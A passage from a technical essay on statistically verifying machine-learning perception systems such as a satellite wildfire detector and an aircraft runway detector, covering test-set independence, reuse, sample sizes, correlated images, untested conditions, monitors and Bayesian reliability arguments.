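The developers' list may omit most of the model's training data. Many teams start from a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on a large collection of data, and adapt it to their task. Xwing's runway detector started from networks trained on ImageNet and COCO, two public collections of labelled photographs. Durand and colleagues recommend the same traceability for pretrained models as for a company's own data. This is feasible for ImageNet, but the makers of many recent vision models have not published the contents of the web collections they used for training.

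If a detector is built on a pretrained network, a verification team can't show that public photographs are new to it. The pretraining data may have included a photograph without the label used in the test. This is a weaker leak than training on the labelled example, but it could still make the image easier to recognise. The safest solution is to record new images after both the pretrained network and the finished detector have been frozen. Neither can have been trained on those images, although the training data may include other images of the same places.

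A different problem arises when training and verification images come from the same sensor archive. The wildfire detector's training, internal test and verification images all came from Landsat-8. If the model had learned to depend on some peculiarity of that satellite's processing, it could have passed every test and then failed with the planned camera. A verification team could check for this by adding images from Sentinel-2, which records similar blue and short-wave infrared bands. A large difference in scores between the satellites would be a warning, even though neither has the planned camera.

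### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

The classic experiment on independent teams comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

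Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Using two universities did not prevent these shared failures. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs that one from Virginia failed on.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others considered only one of the two angles (0° and 180°) that three points on a straight line can form. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested. They also cautioned that they had studied one small program and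 that the result might not extend to others.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It tested 48 programs in three programming languages and found 429 shared failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. It traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped, as a single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131.

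Neither experiment involved datasets, but developers and a verification team can also overlook the same difficult condition. Suppose that 100 conditions matter and each team overlooks 10 of them on average. If every condition is equally easy to overlook, both teams will miss about one. If 20 of the conditions are so obscure that each team has a 50% chance of missing any one of them, while nobody misses the rest, both teams will miss about five. In general,

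chance that both miss a condition = (average chance of missing one)² + variance of that chance between conditions

A second team therefore helps least when the difficulty lies in the problem itself. If the two teams share a condition table, the second helps even less. The wildfire table had no class for open pine forest, so nothing in it would have prompted the outside team to look for such forest.

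It would be better for the verification team to write its own list of conditions before reading the developers' list. The two lists can then be used to estimate roughly how many conditions both teams missed, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the developers list 40 conditions, the verification team lists 35, and 28 appear on both, the lists contain 47 different conditions. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50, so about three are missing from both. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the teams overlook conditions independently, when a condition that one team overlooks is more likely to be overlooked by the other.

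### Using a test set more than once

A test dataset can also lose its independence during testing. EASA notes that developers may change the data or the training after a poor test result, which "may invalidate the test data set" and require a new one. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that once developers change a model in response to its score, the new model depends partly on the data that produced the score.

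The effect is small if the developers fix all their candidates in advance. For one model and n randomly chosen images, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With k models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to d, the risk the team is willing to accept, gives

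ε = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

With 1,000 images and d = 0.05, the margin grows slowly:

| Models fixed in advance | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 6.4 |

The formula does not hold in this form if the developers use each score to design the next model. Suppose they submit 100 models that answer "fire" or "no fire" by tossing a coin. They keep the ones that score above 50%, reverse the answers of the ones below, and combine them all by majority vote. The combination will score about 60% on these 1,000 images but only 50% on new ones. This 10-point error exceeds the 6.4-point margin because the developers learned a little about the right answers from each score and combined that information in the vote. Few developers would do this deliberately, but they do something similar when they keep every change that raises the score and drop the rest.

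*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes how the possible error grows when k models are tested on n examples. It grows roughly with √(log k / n) if the models are fixed in advance, but can grow with √(k/n) if they are adapted to earlier results.

Developers rarely come close to this worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could repeatedly check their models against one hidden set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set. One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that successive models tend to make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared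 with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Testing another similar model therefore adds less risk of overfitting than testing an unrelated one.

This is only partly reassuring for a verification team. Competitions often use thousands of test examples, but a safety case may depend on 50 images of a rare condition. With 50 images, the margin is 19 points for one model and 29 points for 100 models fixed in advance. The formula also assumes random sampling, so it does not cover hand-picked edge cases.

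Changing the operating domain after a test is another way of adapting to the result. In Xwing's example, the runway detector failed too often in simulation, and one suggested remedy was to switch it on only within two nautical miles of the runway. That restriction may be sensible, but the test results determined the boundary, so the team needs new data from within that range to confirm that the detector meets the requirement there.

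### Limiting what each test reveals

The simplest protection is to tell the developers less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) lists limited feedback and added noise among the known remedies. Limited feedback works by reducing the number of different models the developers might submit. If they hear only "fail" and stop at the first "pass", they could submit only five different models in five rounds, because each "fail" leads to just one next model. If they receive an exact score, each of the 1,001 possible scores could lead to a different next model. Mania and colleagues use this kind of count to derive a guarantee for adaptive testing.

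The next table applies the count to five rounds on 1,000 random images, at the same 5% risk. It assumes that the developers learn about the test images only from the feedback.

| What developers learn after each round | Models they might submit | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail overall | 5 | 5.1 |
| Pass or fail on each of four requirements | 54,241 | 8.5 |
| The exact number of errors | About 10¹² | 12.5 |
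| Which images failed | More than 10¹²⁰⁰ | No useful limit |

Coarse feedback, such as a bare "fail", preserves the test set well but doesn't tell developers whether to look at cities, clouds or the labels. Xwing's compromise is to describe the failure without showing the images, which is usually worth the extra leakage. Developers who learn that the model raises false alarms over dense cities can collect images of many cities, whereas learning that it fails on image 14 mostly encourages a fix for that image alone.

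Limiting the number of submissions also helps, and it gives developers a reason to find obvious faults on their internal test data first. Xwing's proposal sets no such limit and calls for repeating the whole process until the model performs satisfactorily. The verification team should agree on a limit before the first test and log every attempt. Reviewers need the log because a pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

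Another option is to add noise to the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a practical method for reusing a held-out set while developers keep adapting their models. According to Mania and colleagues, in the worst case, noise-based methods can support quadratically more evaluations than exact scores. These methods suit long projects with large test sets better than a final safety test on a few hundred images, where the noise could decide whether a model passes.

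Reserve sets keep some of the data unopened, as Kaggle does for its final rankings. Dividing the data into many small reserves can be less precise than reusing all of it with limited feedback. If a team splits 1,000 images into five sets of 200 and uses one per round, the margin covering all five rounds is 11.5 points. If it uses all 1,000 images in every round and reports only an overall pass or fail, the margin is 5.1 points. However, separate reserves also protect against the risk that somebody sees the images, which the formula ignores. A good compromise is to use most of the data for repeated tests with limited feedback, and to open one reserve of reasonable size once, on the model that will go into service.

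Collecting new images gives the strongest protection, but it takes time. A team that needs new images of summer fires in Oregon may have to wait until next summer. Because Hawkins and colleagues published the Tokyo failures, any later version of the wildfire detector needs a test on other large cities as well. The team can still release the old images to the developers for diagnosis and keep testing new versions on them to check that an old fault has not returned, as long as it no longer counts them as independent evidence.

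### What separation costs

Developers often know more than anyone else about the sensor and the model's weaknesses. A verification team that never talks to them may choose unrealistic images, misread the data or overlook a fault the developers could have pointed out. Closer contact might have prevented the mismatch between the wildfire verification team's fire sizes and the condition table.

The developers can share most of this knowledge without learning which places and images the verification team has chosen. They can explain how the sensor works, list the failures they have seen and answer questions about file formats. The team should still write its own list of conditions first, so that the developers' view of what is difficult doesn't replace its own. The team's questions can also reveal what it plans to test. If it asks for details about sensor performance over snow, the developers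 can infer that snow will probably be in the test.

Repairs also take longer when the developers can't see what went wrong. A one-line description may not be enough to diagnose a failure like the wildfire detector's misplaced mask, which remains unexplained. The verification team can then release the image, log the date and add a new example of the same condition to the test set in its place. It should do this sooner when a dangerous fault is already in service, because a quick repair matters more than keeping a few test images secret.

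A second team and a second dataset cost money, and the University of York accepts that projects will balance rigour against cost. The cost depends heavily on the type of data. Landsat images are free, so most of the extra cost for a satellite detector comes from selecting and labelling them. A ground-vehicle project would have to pay for more driving. It could follow Xwing's approach and collect data for both teams in one campaign, which is much cheaper than sending out two crews. Part of the saving could pay for an outside organisation to plan a few drives through places the developers have never visited.

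## What a verification result can and cannot show

A verification team can use its images to find conditions in which a model fails, or to estimate how often it will fail in service. A few well-chosen images may be enough to find a failure, as they were over Tokyo. Estimating a failure rate takes a probability sample, and the lower the permitted rate, the larger the sample must be.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

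Software engineers have long distinguished debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which measures how reliable the finished product is (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*). Acceptance testing depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in service, but debug testers usually ignore it. Makers of self-driving cars face the same choice between driving many ordinary miles and staging "scenarios", specific situations that they expect to be dangerous.

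Zhao and colleagues show that whether staged scenarios find more faults than random sampling depends on where the fault lies. Suppose that urban images make up 5% of a wildfire detector's operation, and that the detector fails on 2% of them and on no other images, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 500 images has a 39% chance of containing a failure, while five groups of 100, one for each land type, have an 87% chance. If the fault instead affects 1 in 800 images of a land type that makes up 80% of operation, the overall rate is the same and the random sample still has a 39% chance, but the equal groups have only a 12% chance.

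Faults also differ in how much they matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these without making the product noticeably safer. For the same reason, the number of edge cases a detector fails is a poor guide to its safety until someone estimates how often each case occurs.

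Good evidence about rates is often missing for learned fire detectors. According to *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026), it was unclear whether earlier models for geostationary satellites, which watch one side of the Earth continuously, outperformed existing algorithms across a broad range of atmospheric conditions.

### How many fires a 95% detection claim needs

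Suppose a team draws fires at random from Oregon, takes one image of each, and the detector finds them all. A detector that finds only 95% of fires would find n in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Finding 59 out of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, meaning that a detector below the required rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular detector meets the requirement may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

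If the team allows k misses, it needs the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i fires from n.

| Misses allowed | Fires needed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The smallest test would reject almost half of the detectors that find 99% of fires. The team should choose a row before testing begins. If it plans to use 59 fires and adds 34 more only after a miss, a detector with a 95% detection rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

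Testing five land types separately takes 5 × 59 = 295 fires, and the detector must not miss any. The team needs no further correction for making five claims, because a detector below the required detection rate on even one land type would pass that part less than 5% of the time. But a detector that finds 99% of fires on every land type would have only a 5% chance of passing all five parts. Using 181 fires per land type and allowing up to four misses in each would raise that chance to 83%, but would require 905 fires in total.

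For rare failures, the number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate. Verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Xwing's runway detector had this limit per approach, and its certification set contained 3,488 images. Even if those images were independent and the detector made no errors on them, the result would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 1,200.

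*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives an approximate formula for larger tests in which some failures occur. With a measured failure rate p and n random test cases, the margin is

d = z√(p/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a miss rate of about 2% to within 2 percentage points therefore takes 192 fires, and the detector meets a 5% limit if its measured rate is below 3%. The formula should not be used for a test without failures, because it then gives a margin of zero.

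The wildfire team's selection rules would have produced far too few fires. The rules combined small fires, large fires or no fire with three levels of cloud, giving nine combinations per land type, six of which include a fire. One image of each combination would therefore supply six fires per land type, about a tenth of the 59 needed. If the detector found all six, the result would support a detection rate of at least 61% for that land type. A detector that finds only 80% of fires would find all six about a quarter of the time.

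Three of those six fires would also be below the required size range, and the other three would support a rate of only 37%. Pooling 30 fires from the five land types would raise the figure to 90%, but could not show that the requirement is met for each land type. Both figures overstate what the test supports, because they assume random sampling and the team picked its images by hand.

The same calculation weakens the internal result for false alarms. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 tiles supports, at best, a rate below 0.3% per tile. A detector with a 0.3% rate would raise about four false alarms per frame of roughly 1,400 tiles.

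### Why 20 images of one fire are not 20 trials

These calculations assume that each result is independent of the others. If a satellite photographs one fire 20 times and the detector finds it in the first image, it will probably find it in the next 19, because the smoke, the vegetation and the size of the fire change little. The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs:

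D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of images per fire, and r is the correlation between results for images of the same fire. r is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of images by D gives the approximate number of independent trials.

| Correlation r | Design effect for 20 images of a fire | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
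| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 |

A team can estimate r only if it has several images of each of several fires. With 20 images of a single fire, it can't tell whether the detector handles fires in general or only that one. The safest rule for the wildfire requirement is to count each fire once, because the requirement refers to 95% of fires, not 95% of images.

Xwing's 3,488 certification images came from nine flights, or about 388 per flight. With r = 0.1 they would be worth about 88 independent images, and with r = 0.5 about 18. The requirement is also set per approach. If each flight made one approach and the detector worked on all nine, the result would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 28% per approach.

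Simulation can produce even larger clusters. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) reports 181,000 data points for a simulated car's object detector, all from 500 runs. With r = 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 4,900 independent points. The researchers used the data to estimate how safely an automatic braking system would perform. Estimates that ignored statistical uncertainty never contained the true safety probability, whereas the proposed method's intervals always contained the researchers' measured range for it.

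*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic" claims. The risk is greatest for claims of very low failure rates, which depend on tens of thousands of trials assumed to be independent.

### What an untested condition does to a pass

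The University of York asks for evidence on every defined operating scenario. When some evidence is missing, a team can still calculate the worst possible effect of the gap. If a share u of fires occurs in untested conditions, the overall miss rate is

p = (1 − u) × p_tested + u × p_untested

The team has no evidence about the miss rate in the untested conditions, so it could be as high as 100%. Suppose that 5% of fires occur in those conditions, and that tests show a miss rate of at most 3% everywhere else. The guaranteed bound is

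0.95 × 3% + 5% = 7.85%

The team has therefore not shown that the detector meets a 5% limit, even though it passed in every condition tested. If the detector missed no fires in the untested conditions, the overall miss rate would be at most 2.85%, but the team cannot tell from the tests whether this case or the worst one is true.

Testing the detector on a few random fires from the gap would help much more than adding images of the tested conditions, because even a perfect result in those conditions would leave the bound at 5%. The overall limit holds if the detector misses fewer than 43% of the fires in the gap. If it finds all of seven such fires, the team can be 97.5% confident that it misses fewer than 41%. The team would also need 97.5% confidence in the 3% bound, which takes 122 fires without a miss instead of 99. Together, the two results would support the 5% limit with 95% confidence.

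This supports only a claim about average performance. The wildfire detector's robustness requirement applies to each class in the condition table, so seven fires from a missing class would be far too few to show that the detector meets it.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

To use the bound, a team needs to know what share of operation its data miss. It can estimate this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimator:

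estimated unseen share = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of random samples and f₁ is the number of conditions that appear exactly once. Suppose a team draws 200 fires at random and sorts them into the cells of its condition table. If ten cells contain exactly one fire, an estimated 10/200, or 5%, of future fires will fall in cells with no examples. A condition that appears only once could easily have been missed, so a large number of such conditions suggests that the sample missed others.

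*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the estimator on two artificial distributions with 100 categories each and found that it closely tracked the true unseen share. An estimate from a single small sample is less reliable. *NOVA* (2026) notes that the standard error bounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. For 200 fires, 1/√n is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. The estimator also applies only to the distribution the team sampled, so using it on a hand-picked set like the wildfire images can't show how much of Oregon's operation the set leaves out.

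Conditions with only one or two examples are also poorly tested. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to the share of operation in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They split a model's accuracy into supported and "blind" parts, as in the bound above. They tried the method on motion data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, and reported that about 95% of operation lay in conditions with fewer than five examples.

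The 95% figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the conditions. In one public set of motion data, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement increased the number of conditions from 14 to 78, and the blind share rose too. Even finer divisions produced the 95%. The results were calculated from each condition's share of the sample, so conditions that never appeared counted as zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the existing examples are spread and does not estimate what is missing altogether.

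The method is most useful for comparing datasets under one fixed condition table. It won't reveal a class the table omits, such as open pine forest, because whoever sorts the fires may put those fires under another class.

### Bias that the stated interval does not include

A confidence interval covers the luck of the draw, but not a test set that is easier than real operation. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 test fires also appear in the training data, in other images. The detector finds 99% of these familiar fires and 93% of the new ones. Its measured detection rate is

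0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 93% = 96.6%

with a 95% interval of about 95.5% to 97.7%. The whole interval lies above the 95% requirement, although the detector will find only 93% of fires in service. With 10,000 fires in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 96.2% to 97.0%. More data would make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

If the team can identify the familiar fires, it should remove them. The remaining 400 give a rate of 93%, with an interval of about 90.5% to 95.5%. This estimate is less precise but centred on the right value. If the team knows only that some fires overlap, it can report how the result would change under several assumptions about the size of the effect. Shared labelling errors and repeated use of a test set can bias a score in the same way. None of these problems changes the number of images in the formula, so the interval does not widen to account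 for them.

### Responding to a failure or a gap

A team that finds a problem can narrow the permitted use, collect more data, add a monitor, or track performance in service. Combining these responses often works best, because each leaves a different part of the risk in place.

Restricting when a model is used can make a claim about the model true without making the whole system safe. In a deliberately shortened simulation exercise, Durand and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 5.8 in 1,000 for Xwing's runway detector, 58 times the permitted rate. Their proposed limit of two nautical miles from the runway would exclude about 18% of positions during an approach, under the distribution of distances they assumed, and another instrument would have to guide the aircraft in those positions.

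Excluding urban areas would not remove the wildfire detector's risk either, because Oregon's towns lie inside the service region and the service's 95% requirement covers every active wildfire that the satellites photograph there. Discarding every alert from built-up land would eliminate false alarms on that land, but the service would also miss every fire there, which is the worst case in the earlier bound. If 5% of fires burn on built-up land and the detector misses 3% of the others, the service misses 7.85% of all fires. At that 3% miss rate, it can meet its requirement only if built-up land accounts for no more than about 2.1% of fires.

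Discarding the alerts could also remove correct detections, since Hawkins and colleagues mention false alarms over Tokyo but no missed fires. If the operators instead sent urban alerts to an analyst for review, the team would have to test the model and the analyst together and measure how many alerts the analyst can check during a busy fire season.

The exclusion might still be acceptable if people in towns usually report fires before a satellite passes. Hawkins and colleagues point out that responders would have other sources of information, including observers on the ground. The safety case for the whole service would need evidence of how quickly reports from the ground arrive. It would also need a current map of built-up land, because new housing at the edge of a town could produce false alarms if the map doesn't show it.

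More test data help when the result is uncertain or a condition is untested. If a detector has already missed 20 of 100 randomly chosen fires, a larger test will only measure the failure more precisely, and the developers need to fix the model.

A monitor checks for inputs or outputs that the system should not rely on. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) includes a "safety cage" that runs in parallel with other processes. Xwing's health monitor checks whether the detector's confidence is high enough, whether it has detected the expected runway, whether the corners are geometrically plausible, and whether the estimated position has jumped.

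Suppose a monitor recognises 80% of the fires in the untested 5% and passes them to an analyst. Only 1% of all fires then remain both untested and unrecognised, so the bound on unflagged misses falls from 7.85% to 3.85%. The analyst receives the other 4%, and the service meets its 5% limit if the analyst misses no more than about 29% of them. The 80% figure is the weak point because the team can measure it on unusual conditions it has collected, but the monitor may do worse on conditions nobody thought of.

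Monitors can also cause delays. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes a module that checks detections again on later passes. In one example from arid land at night, it removed all but the brightest of several false detections. Rechecking works better for false signals that change between passes than for something like a factory furnace, which may look the same each time. For Craft Prospect's detector, waiting for another satellite would also use part of the three hours allowed for an alert.

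### Learning from performance in service

Service data include real conditions in their natural proportions, so they are useful for finding gaps and checking the weights in earlier calculations. Hawkins and colleagues plan to compare the detector's output with other fire data on the ground and to update the software where necessary. However, the evidence is uneven because a crew or analyst can investigate a false alarm, but nobody learns of a missed fire unless another source, such as FIRMS, reports it.

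Even a thorough log may leave the right answer unclear. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody has seen whether the car would have crashed without braking, so analysts have to reconstruct that from the recorded data. Similarly, if a fire crew finds no flames, the alert may have been false or the fire may have gone out before the crew arrived.

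The log also needs to record the type of each failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell whether the number of misses was zero, four or anything in between. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who uses such data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

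Operators can limit the harm while they gather evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on staged deployment, in which a small fleet operates first and grows as it builds a record of safe operation. A fire service could begin by sending the detector's alerts only to analysts, who would compare them with existing reports, and let crews rely on them later. Before starting, it should set the conditions for expanding or stopping. After each software update, results from the old model may not apply to the new one. In 2023, Hawkins described keeping a safety case valid throughout a system's lifetime as a continuing research question.

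### Conservative Bayesian arguments

Direct testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. Zhao and colleagues note that showing by mileage alone that a self-driving car is safe would take millions or billions of miles. Bayesian methods can reduce the testing needed by counting other evidence, such as a good development process or the record of similar systems. The assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

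Few assessors can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites papers on the method from 2011 onwards, written for safety-critical software.

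Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit b. With no failures in n independent trials, the least favourable prior puts all of the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The resulting confidence in the limit is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a target of 1 in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000.

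| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with well-founded confidence of 90% needs far fewer trials than the 30,000 in a direct test. An assessor with 50% confidence needs slightly more than 30,000, although the two methods define confidence differently. The method also requires the assessor to state the prior belief, so a reviewer can challenge it.

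The main objection is that the conclusion can depend more on this belief than on the test results. At 95%, no testing is needed at all, and a learned perception component rarely has a record that would justify such a figure. A good internal score is weak support for that figure if the score may depend on shared labels or familiar places. Zhao and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for very reliable systems but acknowledge that finding suitable priors for self-driving cars is an open problem.

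A system may also pass a long run of tests because the procedure for choosing test cases systematically avoids the inputs on which the system fails, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out. The assessor needs separate evidence to rule this out, and the condition table and sampling method can supply some of it.

A single failure can overturn the simplest version of the argument. After a failure, the least favourable prior is the one that places all the assessor's confidence in the limit on a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so confidence in the limit falls to zero. Assessors can avoid this by stating more about their beliefs, for example by giving a lowest plausible failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) examines more detailed priors. If the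 prior is detailed enough and gives some probability to the software having no faults, confidence can still grow as successes accumulate after a failure. But it is hard to argue that a neural network that interprets natural images could be free of faults.

### Arguments from scenarios, simulation and proof

Scenario-based arguments offer a different way to demonstrate low failure rates. Testers treat each situation as a stratum and weight its failure rate by how often the situation occurs, so they can do most of their testing on rare, dangerous situations. *CUBICS* (2026) develops this approach for learned components, with a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one global rate.

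The method is only as good as the list of situations, the tests within each one and the weights. Zhao and colleagues stress that the remaining risk is unknown even when a team has covered 100% of its scenarios. The weights can also become outdated as new roads open and other conditions change.

Scenario tests often rely on simulation, which adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the failure rates in simulated and real tests agree within a chosen tolerance. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%. An improved simulator produces 58 in 2,000, or 2.9%, which agrees with the real rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83%, plus or minus about 0.15 percentage points.

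That narrow interval applies only to the simulator's failure rate. The real rate could still differ from it by 2 percentage points, so the extra simulations add much less certainty than they seem to. If the permitted rate were 1 in 10,000, a tolerance of 2 percentage points would be useless, and 500 real scenarios would probably contain no failures to compare. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not cover rare failures and that a team also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

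A successful mathematical proof establishes a property for every input in a precisely defined set, which no number of test images can do. It could justify a stronger prior for a Bayesian argument, or remove one kind of failure from the list that tests have to cover. Amir and colleagues reported in 2026 that their solver had settled, within five minutes, all 2,011 queries about whether Elbit's wildfire detector keeps recognising a fire as it becomes more intense. Properties involving blur were much harder because blur depends on more physical variables.
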